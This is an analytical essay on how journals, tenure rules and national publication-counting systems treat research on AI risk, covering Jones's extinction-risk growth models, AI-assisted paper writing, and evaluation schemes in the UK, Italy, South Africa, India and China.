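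Suppose AI raises annual growth to *g* and carries an annual extinction risk of *δ*, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Using AI for another year brings a gain of *g* and an expected loss of *δv*, so the planner should stop when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is currently about 6. If growth with AI is 10% and the extinction risk is 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, and the planner should use AI until *v* reaches 10.

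How long *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, which economists often use, *v* rises by 1 each time the natural logarithm of consumption rises by 1, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With a common alternative in which additional consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57, after four and a half years and a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and the planner never uses AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

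In a second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

| Effect of AI on consumption | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
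| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |

Infinite consumption hardly changes the answer because utility is capped in this version. Longer lives change it a great deal because the planner trades deaths from disease against deaths from AI, one for one. Caring more about the future widens the difference further. With infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points lowers the first limit from 7.1% to 3.1% and raises the second from 30.4% to 91.2%.

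These high limits depend on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits. He leaves out spending on AI safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. He assumes a single planner, with no rival companies or countries, and sets aside how anyone could enforce a shutdown.

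Jones presented both models, including the 40-year result, in a public lecture on 26 May 2023 that Markus' Academy (2023) summarised. He took a draft marked "Version 0.7" to an NBER conference in September. In that draft's abstract, he wrote that experts "note" a risk of outcomes "including human extinction". In the November working paper, he changed this to say that experts "worry" about outcomes that are "even possibly" extinction, and he kept the new wording in the journal version. American Economic Review: Insights published the paper in its fourth issue of 2024, about a year and a half after the lecture.

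This journal publishes short papers and, despite its name, is not one of the top five. It received 786 submissions in 2025 and accepted 3.4%. Its editors either reject a paper or accept it on condition of minor changes, so authors don't spend a year adding extensions to satisfy referees. That suits a simple argument like Jones's, which ran to sixteen printed pages. But the short format probably isn't why he left out safety spending and competition between companies, because the working paper was already short and left them out too.

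Other work soon addressed some of the omissions. In April 2024, before the journal version appeared, Tom Houlden added the option of a pause to the model in a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024). In August 2025 he announced that a coding error had made his results on when to pause wrong, and that with corrected code some pauses were worthwhile. Formal review might not have caught the error either, since referees seldom rerun an author's code. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses safety spending. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

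### Eight rejections for another paper on extinction

Jones held an endowed chair and did not need the article for tenure. Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who also works on growth, had much more trouble publishing a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner, "The Economics of p(doom)". (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) Growiec (2025) reports in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* that seven journals desk-rejected it. One was Futures, an interdisciplinary journal about anticipating the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope. An eighth journal sent the paper to referees and then rejected it.

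One referee objected that the paper's probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec answers that there are no past cases from which to measure how likely humanity is to go extinct after losing control of AI, and that the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on a particular number. In most of its scenarios, even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more to prevent it. The referee also complained that the paper's definition of alignment did not lead to a practical way of achieving it. Growiec thinks this is an unreasonable demand while the alignment problem remains unsolved.

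These objections fit Akerlof's account, but seven desk rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. At the development journals' average desk-rejection rate of 74%, a paper would have a 12% chance of seven desk rejections in a row even if editors decided independently. At the 54% rate of American Economic Review: Insights, the chance would be just over 1%. A commenter on Growiec's post had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, but only after many rejections.

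Growiec blames the journals' preference for empirical work and editors' discomfort with extinction. In a comment elsewhere, Growiec adds that small changes to established models are much easier to publish but tend to be irrelevant to advanced AI or misleading about it. Empirical papers on AI are at a disadvantage because their subject changes while they are in review. In January 2025, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) reported a large experiment on how well language models evaluate economics papers and what biases they have. By March 2026, several of the top five journals were trying out an AI reviewing tool, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). Editors could use the experiment in choosing such a tool only because it came out as a working paper. If it had first appeared in a journal two years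 later, developers would have replaced the models it tested by then.

### Policy reports in political science

Political scientists who work on AI governance often write for governments as well as for each other. A scholar studying how inspectors could verify a limit on AI training might deliver a report to a ministry within weeks, while a journal could take a year or more to accept an article on the same research. But the article generally counts for more toward tenure, as it does under Boston University's rules. The safest course is therefore to write up the research as both a government report and a journal article.

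Departments have reason to be cautious about counting impact. The political scientist Kevin Munger complains in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that a bad study still counts toward tenure if it goes viral. A policy report can likewise attract attention because its conclusion is convenient for a government. A committee that gave full credit for citations by officials would need a reviewer to judge whether the officials had good reason to cite the report.

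Munger objects that the academic system rewards producing papers and little else. Reading does not count toward tenure, and many academics have told him privately that they barely read because writing takes up all their time. He would like social scientists to check the data analysis that amateurs now do with AI and to set up more public kinds of peer review, but an assistant professor would do better in the tenure review by spending a year on another article than on this work. Munger does not object to universities being slow. He defends tenure because it lets researchers maintain surveys and other data for decades and report null results without losing their jobs. Scholars who want to know whether AI regulation works over twenty years will need that protection.

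### Paying for public evaluation

The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded by the economist David Reinstein, already offers public peer review of research that is free online, mainly in economics and quantitative social science. It publishes experts' reports and numerical ratings together with the author's reply. It pays these evaluators at least $200, or $400 if they are experienced, and aims for an average of $450 including prizes. Authors can submit the same paper to a journal at any time, so they can still get the credit a journal would bring.

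Evaluators' ratings include a comparison with journal tiers, so a committee could learn that two specialists consider a working paper good enough for a leading journal, perhaps years before such a journal accepts it. This is close to Heckman and Moktan's proposal that departments judge papers by reading them, except that outsiders do the reading. The organisation can also check its ratings against where papers eventually appear. If the two always matched, the ratings would only let a committee know the journal outcome earlier. If they often differed, the committee would have to decide which to trust, and most committees know the journals much better.

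The Unjournal expects that universities and funders may take years to count its evaluations. Until then, agreeing to one is a risk for an author, because a harsh evaluation stays public while a journal's rejection is private. The organisation also evaluates reports by think tanks and policy organisations that were never meant for a journal, which could help political scientists show that their policy work is sound. But these reports have to use formal quantitative methods, so a study of what AI regulators can learn from nuclear inspections would probably not qualify.

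Paying every referee at this rate would cost more than current submission fees bring in. The twelve development journals sent roughly 4,400 papers to referees in 2025, if the average desk-rejection rate applies to all submissions. Two reports on each at $450 would cost about $3.9 million. The Journal of Development Economics introduced a $50 submission fee in 2026, which would pay for a ninth of one report. Siemroth (2024), in *Economics Peer Review*, suggests paying referees only if they are prompt, which would cost less.

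### A year of AI-assisted papers

Joshua Gans, an economist who writes about AI, spent 2025 testing how many papers he could produce with AI helping at every stage. He had earlier used OpenAI's o1-pro to write a paper in under an hour, and *Economics Letters* published it. He then worked through a list of ideas he had never developed, skipped the usual seminars and conversations with colleagues, and sent the results to journals to see whether they were any good. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, Gans reported in January 2026 that journals had accepted a few of the papers and asked him to revise a few others. None of the acceptances came from a top journal, though he had submitted to several.

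Gans had checked the algebra carefully, but some papers contained subtler mistakes, such as errors about what each player in a game knows or whether an outcome is really an equilibrium. He said that such a mistake was rarely noticed by more than one referee, but that "thankfully, there was always one". Gans learned of these mistakes from the referees, so his account would leave out any that they all missed. If each of three referees had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing a mistake, all three would miss it about 30% of the time. Ben Golub, one of the creators of the reviewing tool Refine, says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already read, though he has an interest in saying so.

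The other problem was that Gans finished papers he should have abandoned. When research is difficult, an economist has to keep asking whether an idea is worth the effort. With AI doing much of the work, Gans completed papers on waiting at airports and leaving theatres, and learned only from referees that the ideas were not very significant. He considers the experiment a failure and now plans to wait at least a month before releasing anything. He used models from 2025, so his results are weak evidence of how many mistakes newer ones would make. Better mathematics would not in itself make an idea more important.

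Gans expects the number of papers to return roughly to normal once economists learn this lesson, but others have kept producing them. Economist Writing Every Day's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes one academic who used AI to write more papers in part of a year than forty economists would need for tenure at Florida. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, used AI to help write a working paper and concluded that anyone can now easily turn an idea into something that looks like a standard paper. In *Robots and ravens*, he says this is good for the growth of knowledge but expects it to cause "huge problems" for journal publication as a credential for jobs and tenure. Many of the additional papers will be plausible enough to publish, so journals will have to reject more of them.

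If Rasmusen is right about editors, AI also removes their reason for preferring difficult papers, because pages of advanced mathematics no longer prove that the author is clever or has worked hard. Editors could respond by looking for important ideas, as Akerlof wants, which would help economists like Growiec. They could also rely more on authors' names and universities, which would help economists like Jones. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that the editor-in-chief of Organization Science, a management journal, would rather design a new way of evaluating research than adjust peer review. An assistant professor whose tenure review is two years away will still need acceptances from existing journals.

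## National rules for counting publications

American departments write their own publication rules, but in many other countries a ministry, a national agency or a group of funders writes them for every university. Some national rules determine who may apply for a professorship. Others determine how much money a university gets, and each university decides how hard to press its staff to publish.

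### Graded outputs in the United Kingdom

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national exercise that rates UK research and allocates funding based on the ratings. Universities submit work by subject, and panels of academics read and grade it. The next exercise is in 2029. REF 2029 (2025) last updated its rules for outputs on 22 January 2026 and planned to finalise them later that year.

The funders count outputs by department, not by person. Each subject area submits 2.5 outputs for every full-time researcher, so a philosophy department with 12 full-time researchers would submit 30. Grades for outputs make up 55% of the department's overall result. Engagement and impact make up 25%, and strategy, people and research environment make up 20%, according to REF 2029. Each of the 30 outputs is therefore worth about 1.8% of the department's result.

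The REF has no list of approved journals. An output must come from research, which the funders define as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared", and must become public between January 2021 and December 2028. Conference papers, software, datasets and policy analyses all qualify. A confidential report to a government also qualifies if the government lets the panel read it, which makes these rules more favourable to political scientists than Boston University's. Panels may not rate an output higher or lower because of its form. Fields differ mainly in what academics choose to write and how each panel judges it.

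In the 2021 exercise, departments had to submit at least one output from every researcher. The 2029 rules set no minimum, and a department that submits more than five from one person has to explain why. A philosopher who spends four years on one hard problem is therefore less of a liability to the department than before.

The new rules also change the value of a job candidate's publications to a university. A university can submit an output only if it employed an author in a research role for at least a year, at a minimum of a fifth of full-time hours. That employment must overlap with either the date the work became public or some of the research behind it, normally in the two years before publication. A department therefore gains nothing in the REF from articles a candidate published before arriving, and no university can submit an article that a doctoral student wrote alone. The funders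 wanted universities to hire people for their future work, though earlier articles still show that a candidate can publish.

Books are an exception. A university can submit a book published up to five years before its author arrived, if it appeared within the REF period, and can ask the panel to count it as two outputs. This gives British departments a reason to prefer candidates with a recent book, although few philosophers have one when they apply.

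A slow journal can move the credit for an article from one university to another. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at Leeds submits an article just before moving to a permanent job at Bristol, and it comes out 29 months later, as in the earlier estimate for Philosophical Studies. Leeds has missed the two-year window, and Bristol can submit the article to the REF because it employs the author at publication. If the REF team counted the work as public from the date of an earlier preprint, Leeds would probably keep the credit.

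### Italy's qualification for professors

Italy counted publications person by person. Under a law of 2010, academics normally needed a national qualification, the *abilitazione scientifica nazionale*, before a university could appoint them as associate or full professors. MIUR's *Decreto 7 giugno 2016, n. 120* (2016), issued by what was then the education ministry, set the criteria. Candidates first had to reach a threshold on at least two of three indicators, which differed by field. These are the indicators for associate professors:

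| Period | Most sciences, including computer science, and psychology | Philosophy, law, economics, political science |
|---|---|---|
| Last five years | Articles in journals in Scopus or Web of Science | Articles in scientific journals and chapters in books |
| Last ten years | Citations | Articles in class A journals |
| Last ten years | h-index | Books |

A researcher has an h-index of 5 if five of their publications have at least five citations each, but they do not have six with at least six each. Besides reaching the thresholds, a would-be associate professor of philosophy needed a national commission to read up to ten of their publications and judge them to be of high quality overall. The commission also required three other achievements, such as a competitive grant, a prize or a place on an editorial board.

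As the decree was worded, even computer scientists could count only journal articles toward the first indicator. Conference papers in the databases could still raise their citation counts and h-index, so a computer scientist who published only at conferences could qualify on those two indicators. Philosophers could not qualify this way because citations did not count in philosophy.

Thresholds varied widely even between neighbouring subjects. MIUR's *D.M. 8 agosto 2018, n. 589* (2018) set thresholds of three articles, 18 citations and an h-index of 2 for prospective associate professors of mathematical logic, compared with eight articles, 106 citations and an h-index of 5 in numerical analysis.

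ANVUR, Italy's agency for evaluating universities, keeps the journal lists. A class A journal must use peer review, and ANVUR must also find either that the journal's articles did well in the national research assessment or that the journal has significant impact. Its *Regolamento per la classificazione delle riviste nelle aree non bibliometriche* (2019) set out how it would classify journals and update the lists. The standard for a "scientific" journal is much lower than for class A. *Elenco delle riviste scientifiche dell'Area 10* (2026), the March 2026 list for literature and art, includes *About Larkin*, a journal about the poet Philip Larkin. Some entries have a starting year. For example, an article in *Abside* counts as scientific only if it appeared in 2017 or later. An author who publishes in a journal before ANVUR lists it may therefore never get the credit.

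### A gap in 2026

The Italian parliament abolished the qualification in July 2026 through *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129*. Candidates will instead declare that they meet minimum requirements for their field, and the university's selection committee will check. The minister sets the requirements by decree, on a proposal from ANVUR. The requirements must take account of teaching, funded projects and "minimum indicators" of the quantity and continuity of publications, so some counting will continue.

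The law came into force on 8 August and gave the minister ninety days, until 6 November, to issue this decree. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026) reported in *Reclutamento universitario* on 4 November that the decrees were behind schedule. The old rules still apply, but CNSU (2026), the national council of university students, notes that the last chance to apply for the old qualification closed on 10 November 2025. Researchers who already hold it can use it until it expires, but those who met the standard only after the November 2025 deadline can get neither the old qualification nor the new status.

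The delay matters most to researchers on fixed-term contracts that lead to an associate professorship. According to CNSU, someone whose contract is about to run out would lose the post, not just wait longer for promotion. A philosopher in that position could have ten articles in class A journals and still lose the post. Publishing in a faster journal would not help, because journals did not cause the delay.

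### South Africa, India and China

South Africa pays universities for publications under the Research Outputs Policy, which its Department of Higher Education and Training adopted in 2015. An article in an accredited journal earns one unit, a peer-reviewed paper in published conference proceedings earns half a unit, and a scholarly book can earn up to ten units. The department keeps a list of South African journals and also accepts those in several international indexes, including Web of Science and Scopus. The values are the same in every field, which favours subjects where people write many short papers.

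Authors share the unit for an article. If a philosopher writes a conference paper with three computer scientists at foreign universities, the philosopher's South African university gets an eighth of a unit, compared with a full unit for a solo article. Papers with several authors are common in technical AI safety and rare in philosophy, so the formula penalises the kind of collaboration a philosopher might want.

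India's University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates universities, used a points system in its 2018 regulations on hiring and promotion. An article starts at 10 points in the humanities and social sciences and 8 in the sciences, with more if the journal has an impact factor. A full paper at an international conference earns 7 points if the conference was abroad and 5 if it was in India. Talks, conference papers and policy documents together can make up at most 30% of the total points. An outside applicant for an associate professorship needs 75 points and at least seven journal publications, so conference papers cannot replace articles entirely.

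From 2019 the UGC-CARE list determined which journals counted. The UGC created it to keep out journals that publish almost anything for a fee. In February 2025 it announced the end of the list and told universities to judge journals themselves, using suggested criteria. This could help a philosopher who publishes in a new but serious journal that the list had left out. But two universities can also disagree about the same article, and the author may not know how a university will judge it until after applying. Draft regulations from January 2025 proposed replacing points with a broader judgement of a candidate's "notable contributions".

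In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop relying on counts of papers in the Science Citation Index, a part of Web of Science, and to stop paying cash rewards for those papers. For basic research, evaluators were to read "representative works", normally no more than five papers per person, with at least a third from Chinese journals. The science ministry also recognised reports at leading academic conferences as high-quality papers, alongside articles in leading Chinese and international journals. In December the education ministry issued similar instructions for philosophy and the social sciences, where the most important index is the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, which Nanjing University compiles. China has no national points scale for publications. Universities decide which journals and conferences are good enough, so they have considerable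 freedom to keep using the indexes in practice.

### One philosopher's three outputs

Suppose a philosopher is the sole author of three works. The first is an article in an indexed journal on why an AI system might resist shutdown. The second is a full paper on a test for such resistance, published in the proceedings of a computer science conference. The third is a forum post that many AI safety researchers cite. The table shows what each would earn under the rules described above.

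| System | Journal article | Conference paper | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** (REF 2029) | Grade from a panel, if the university submits it | Same | Possibly the same |
| **Italy** (2016 criteria) | One article, and one class A article if the journal is on that list | Probably one book chapter, if the proceedings have an ISBN | Nothing |
| **South Africa** (2015 policy) | One unit for the university | Half a unit for the university | Nothing |
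| **India** (2018 regulations) | At least 10 points and one journal publication | 5 or 7 points at an international conference | Nothing |
| **China** (2020 instructions) | Can be a representative work | Can be one if the university recognises the conference | No national credit |

In Italy, a philosopher's article counted only if its journal was on ANVUR's list for the field, whether or not Scopus covered the journal. A recent article in a class A journal counted toward two indicators, while a conference paper counted toward only one. The ministry ignored any publication without a correct identifying code, such as a journal's ISSN or a book's ISBN, so a forum post could not count however many people cited it.

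A forum post is most likely to count in the UK. The REF 2029 guidance still refers universities to REF 2021's *Annex K*, a glossary of output types, for the range of work they can submit. In Solent University's copy, a working paper is circulated to invite discussion and may be a preprint or self-published. A post containing original research seems to fit. Under the 2021 rules, the university could also add up to 300 words to explain the research process if this was not clear from the work.

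Submitting the post would still be risky. Citations on a forum don't show a philosophy panel that the argument is rigorous, and the panel has to judge the post as it stands. If the post is an early draft of the article, the panel will assess the material they share only once. If it decides the two are one output, it will score the missing output as unclassified, which is worse than submitting an ordinary article instead of the post.

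A university can submit the same output to more than one subject, so the conference paper could go to both philosophy and computer science, where the panels would grade it separately. The article may not have this advantage. The philosophy panel can also ask computer scientists for advice. An American tenure committee could seek such advice too, but few have a procedure for it.

### What universities do with the rules

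British departments don't have to submit journal articles, but about four-fifths of the outputs they submitted across all subjects in the 2014 and 2021 exercises were articles. The share was lower in the humanities, where academics write more books, and computer scientists submitted many conference papers. These figures don't prove that departments hold back good work in other forms, because academics write more articles than anything else. But departments choose which outputs to submit, and a cautious head of department who has filled all but one place with good articles has little reason to use the last one on a forum post.

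The 2029 guidance may encourage more variety. *Cultivating conformity or promoting pluralism?* (2026), from the British International Studies Association, interprets the guidance's wording as a deliberate move away from treating research as a set of countable products. But the 2021 rules already allowed working papers and reports, and most departments still relied on articles, so new wording won't necessarily change what a department thinks will get a high grade.

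Italian universities have their own internal scoring schemes, and some value conference papers even less than the national rules did. Università di Trieste's *Discipline ST*, which covers science and technology, gives a peer-reviewed paper in indexed international proceedings a weight of 1. An article gets 9 if its journal ranks above the 90th percentile in its field, 6 if between the 70th and the 90th, and 3 even if between the 20th and the 50th. These weights are hard to reconcile with the Computing Research Association's view that conference papers are equal or preferable to articles. The University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore, 2024) puts refereed proceedings with an ISBN in a residual category along with articles in unindexed journals.

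In South Africa, the government pays the publication subsidy to the university, which decides what the author gets. Some universities have passed part of the subsidy to the author, either into a research account or as income. A philosopher at such a university would have a direct financial reason to turn a forum post into an article, or to split one long article into two short ones. The next section covers studies of how authors respond to such incentives.

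Local practice can also be more generous than national rules. In 2017 Zhejiang University, one of China's leading universities, announced that widely read online articles could count toward promotion in the same way as journal articles. Critics objected that this rewarded popularity, and that state media had a large influence on what became popular. A post on an English-language AI safety forum would probably not have qualified, because the policy mainly covered Chinese news sites and social media. A university can therefore choose to count online writing, but it then needs a better measure of quality than the number of readers.

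### Agreements to stop counting

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) began at a meeting of cell biologists in 2012. It mainly calls on universities and funders to stop judging individual articles or researchers by the Journal Impact Factor, an average of citations to a journal's recent articles. A few highly cited papers can raise this average for the whole journal, so it is a poor measure of any one article. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a broader agreement in 2022. Its members promise to rely mainly on expert judgement, supported by numbers, and to stop using the impact factor and the h-index inappropriately.

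Neither agreement is legally binding, and signing one may change little. In Italy, for example, ANVUR joined CoARA, but CNSU warns that the requirements now being drafted could reproduce the old system under a new name, with indicators from Scopus and Web of Science. It objects that these commercial databases cover the humanities, the social sciences and work in Italian badly, and that scholars can't check how they choose journals. CNSU wants ANVUR to exclude the impact factor and calculate any remaining indicators from open databases such as OpenAlex. ADI (2026), the Italian association of doctoral researchers, has called ANVUR's journal classes arbitrary and argued that a doctorate should be enough to enter a competition for a post.

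Ciavarella and Cacucciolo also think the reform still relies too much on numbers. They cite John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and has a fairly short list of publications. They argue that the world's best universities ask for a few works and have independent experts read them. Jumper is a striking but easy example, since nobody needs a count to recognise a Nobel laureate. A committee has to choose among people whose best work is recent or still to come, and experts who read only a few papers would have to be good at predicting which of them will matter.

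The new Italian law does allow for committees to read candidates' work. Candidates will present between ten and fifteen publications, depending on the advertisement, and discuss their contents with the committee. Philosophers in the earlier job-market survey had a median of four publications when they got their first permanent post, so a committee could probably read everything a young philosopher had written.

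Narrative CVs are another way to reduce counting. Instead of listing every publication, applicants describe a few contributions and explain why they matter. The Royal Society published an early template, the Résumé for Researchers, in 2019. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, has since adopted a version with sections on knowledge, the development of other people, the research community and wider society. Our philosopher's forum post might be a line near the bottom of an ordinary CV, but the philosopher could use the first section of this one to explain that researchers at two companies had adopted the test from the post, and name them.

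Funders have adopted narrative CVs more readily than hiring committees have. A grant panel can require everyone to use one form, but job candidates apply to many departments and usually attach a full list of publications anyway. Committees can also easily look up the metrics that a narrative CV leaves out. Utrecht University in the Netherlands went further than most when it announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion. More than 150 Dutch academics signed an open letter against the national reform behind this decision, arguing that vaguer criteria would make careers more arbitrary. Even with Utrecht's change in policy, a hiring committee may still be impressed by a famous journal.

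### Judgement and connections

Publication counts protect candidates who have no connections on the committee. If a candidate from an unknown university has six articles in class A journals, a committee that prefers a colleague's former student has to justify its choice. Without a count, it can say that the student's work is more original. In Astrid's *Il ddl università penalizza il merito*, critics of the Italian reform call abolishing the national qualification a step backward that would damage transparency and merit.

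The old system, however, gave weak protection against favouritism. The qualification made people eligible for posts, but universities still chose among them in local competitions, so a favoured candidate who met the thresholds could be chosen over better ones. Antoniotti (2026), in *Concorsi universitari*, argues that neither the new law nor a national competition would end local favouritism. He wants universities to recruit only from outside and to handle promotions separately.

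Parliament's own remedy is to choose most committee members by lot. For a professorship, the university normally picks one member, and the other four are drawn from a national list. For a tenure-track post, the university picks one member and two are drawn. The smaller committee is much easier for a local favourite's supporters to control. Suppose the list has 60 outside professors, six of whom would back the favourite regardless of merit. If the university's member also backs the favourite, the supporters need two of the four drawn places for a majority on a committee of five, and the chance of that is about 5%. On a committee of three, they need only one of the two drawn places, and the chance is 19%. Fields with fewer than forty professors available for the draw use three members even for professorships.

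The law also lets a university advertise for a specialist in a particular topic, if that topic appears in the official description of the discipline. This could help a university that needs a philosopher of AI, but CNSU fears that some universities will describe the candidate they already have in mind. It wants the ministry to fix how much each part of the assessment counts, with publications at 55 to 70% of the total, and to make committees give written reasons for their scores. This is a compromise between counting and free judgement, because experts would still judge the quality of each article within those fixed weights. The national anti-corruption authority will also advise the ministry on the principles behind the decrees, under an agreement reported in il Giornale's *Università, MUR-ANAC firmano protocollo per trasparenza nei concorsi e reclutamento* (2026).

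Drawing lots puts candidates in new subjects at a disadvantage. Professors chosen at random from a whole discipline are less likely to be the candidate's friends, but they are also less likely to know the AI safety literature. A historian of medieval philosophy who has to assess an article on shutting down AI systems, a computer science conference paper and a forum post may well rely on the name of the journal.

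## Studies of how publication counting changes research

Academics have an obvious reason to write what their universities and governments reward. Showing that they do so is harder, because research changes for many other reasons and nobody can observe the articles an author decided not to write. Researchers have therefore studied places where the rules changed suddenly, or compared groups that fare differently under the same rules. The best-known case is Australia in the 1990s.

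### Payment per article in Australia

From 1995 the Australian government based part of each university's research funding on how many publications it reported. A refereed article earned the same amount in any journal. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, puts the value of one article at A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, when a book was worth five times as much.

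Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index into quarters by how often their articles were cited. She measured Australian universities' share of the articles in each quarter. The table shows the percentage change in that share before and after universities began reporting their publications in 1993.

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | Social sciences only, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
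|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% | +13% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% | +63% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% | +28% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% | +65% |

Other explanations account for little of this growth. New universities produced less than a third of the additional papers, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, did not receive money under the formula, and their output had no similar turning point. Butler also points to Spain, where researchers had received bonuses since 1989 for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and their output also rose above its long-term trend.

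Given these comparisons, Australian academics probably published more because universities earned money for it. The move toward little-cited journals is less clear in the social sciences, where publication in the second most-cited quarter of journals grew almost as much as in the least-cited quarter.

Butler's more controversial claim was that the quality of Australian research had suffered. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. In *Perverse effects of output based research funding* (2017), Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström repeated the analysis with longer time series and found that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had improved. They struggled to find the decline even in a reconstruction of Butler's data, and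 argued that any effect of the funding formula on quality was positive.

Critics also said that Butler had looked for effects too soon after the policy changed. Purnell (2019) reports in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* that Butler replied that universities knew about the change in advance and responded before the rules formally took effect. She added that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, though growth there was slower, and she rejected the assumption that papers in low-impact journals are poor.

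Her reply about timing is plausible for the number of papers, since universities were reporting them two years before any money depended on the count. It is less convincing for citations, because Australia had already dropped to tenth place by 1993, before most of the additional papers appeared.

Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, asks how the two sides could reach such different conclusions. Part of the answer may be that total citations can rise while the average per paper falls. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers in highly cited journals, with ten citations each, and 100 in little-cited journals, with two each. If the first group grows by 28% and the second doubles, total citations rise by 40%, from 1,200 to 1,680, while the average falls from 6 to 5.1. But van den Besselaar and his colleagues say that quality rose as well as the total, so this can't explain the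 whole dispute. Their evidence also doesn't prove that the formula improved anything, because over a longer time series more causes could have contributed. The increase in output is much better established than either a rise or a fall in quality.

### Rewards for one kind of publication

Norway also funds universities partly by publication count, but takes quality into account. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared Norway with Australia in 2016 and concluded that the Norwegian model worked better. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argued that the evidence in the comparison contradicted that conclusion.

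Another problem with the Norwegian model is that dividing credit among co-authors may fail to reward collaboration properly. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations and evaluation, attributes this finding to Bloch and Schneider. South Africa's formula may have the same problem.

Counting rules can also change what kind of papers researchers publish. Purnell noticed that Indonesian academics were moving from journal articles to conference papers on a scale not seen elsewhere in South East Asia. Government guidelines from 2012, 2014 and 2017 had encouraged publication in international databases but did not distinguish between the two, and conference papers were usually quicker and easier to publish. In the conference series that Indonesians used most, a growing share of the conferences took place in Indonesia.

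Purnell checked three databases to make sure the increase did not just reflect one database's coverage, and compared shares rather than raw numbers. The link to promotion rules is still an inference from timing and policy documents. If that inference is right, academics outside computer science would write more conference papers with full credit from their universities, though not necessarily for selective conferences.

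In Britain, by contrast, journal articles rose from 57% of the work universities submitted for national assessment in 2001 to 77% in 2014, according to a study by Marques and colleagues that Purnell cites. This is weaker evidence about what academics wrote, because universities choose what to submit.

### Journal rankings and work between disciplines

An article on AI safety may need ideas from philosophy, economics and machine learning. A journal list that ranks one discipline's journals highest will undervalue such work, even if nobody intended it to. Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* by comparing three British centres for innovation studies with three leading business schools. The centres study where new technologies come from and how they affect society. The comparison used papers that researchers at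 the six institutions published from 2006 to 2010.

Their main measure of interdisciplinarity, Rao-Stirling diversity, depends on how many subjects a group publishes in, how evenly its papers are spread among them, and how far apart the subjects are. For every ordered pair of different subjects *i* and *j*, one multiplies their shares of the papers, *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*, by the distance between them, *d<sub>ij</sub>*, and adds the results. The distance is close to zero if papers in the two subjects cite similar literature and close to one if they do not. A department with half its papers in ethics and half in computer science, at a distance of 0.9, would have a diversity of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the second half were in political philosophy, at a distance of 0.2 from ethics, its diversity would be 0.1.

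Rafols and colleagues scored each paper by its journal's rank on the Association of Business Schools' list, from 1 for the lowest rank to 5 for the highest.

| Centre or school | Diversity of papers | Papers in listed journals | Average journal score | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation) | 0.81 | 43% | 2.82 | 2.69 |
| Sussex (innovation) | 0.78 | 51% | 2.65 | 5.11 |
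| Manchester (innovation) | 0.73 | 74% | 2.54 | 3.50 |
| Imperial (business) | 0.72 | 69% | 3.36 | 5.30 |
| Warwick (business) | 0.68 | 79% | 3.01 | 2.91 |
| London (business) | 0.60 | 93% | 3.92 | 5.04 |

All three business schools had higher journal scores than all three innovation centres, but their papers were not consistently cited more. Sussex's papers, for example, averaged about three-quarters more citations than Warwick's despite a lower journal score. The range of subjects the journals covered helps explain this mismatch. Subject diversity fell steadily from 0.78 among the lowest-ranked journals to 0.57 among the highest, which were mostly in management, business and finance. However, the top group had only 21 journals with usable data, and a small group tends to cover fewer subjects.

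The citation results are also uncertain. Imperial and London came out slightly ahead when Rafols and colleagues adjusted for differences between fields, but Edinburgh came first when they gave less weight to citations from papers with long reference lists. They counted citations only until October 2010, so the newest papers had hardly any time to be cited.

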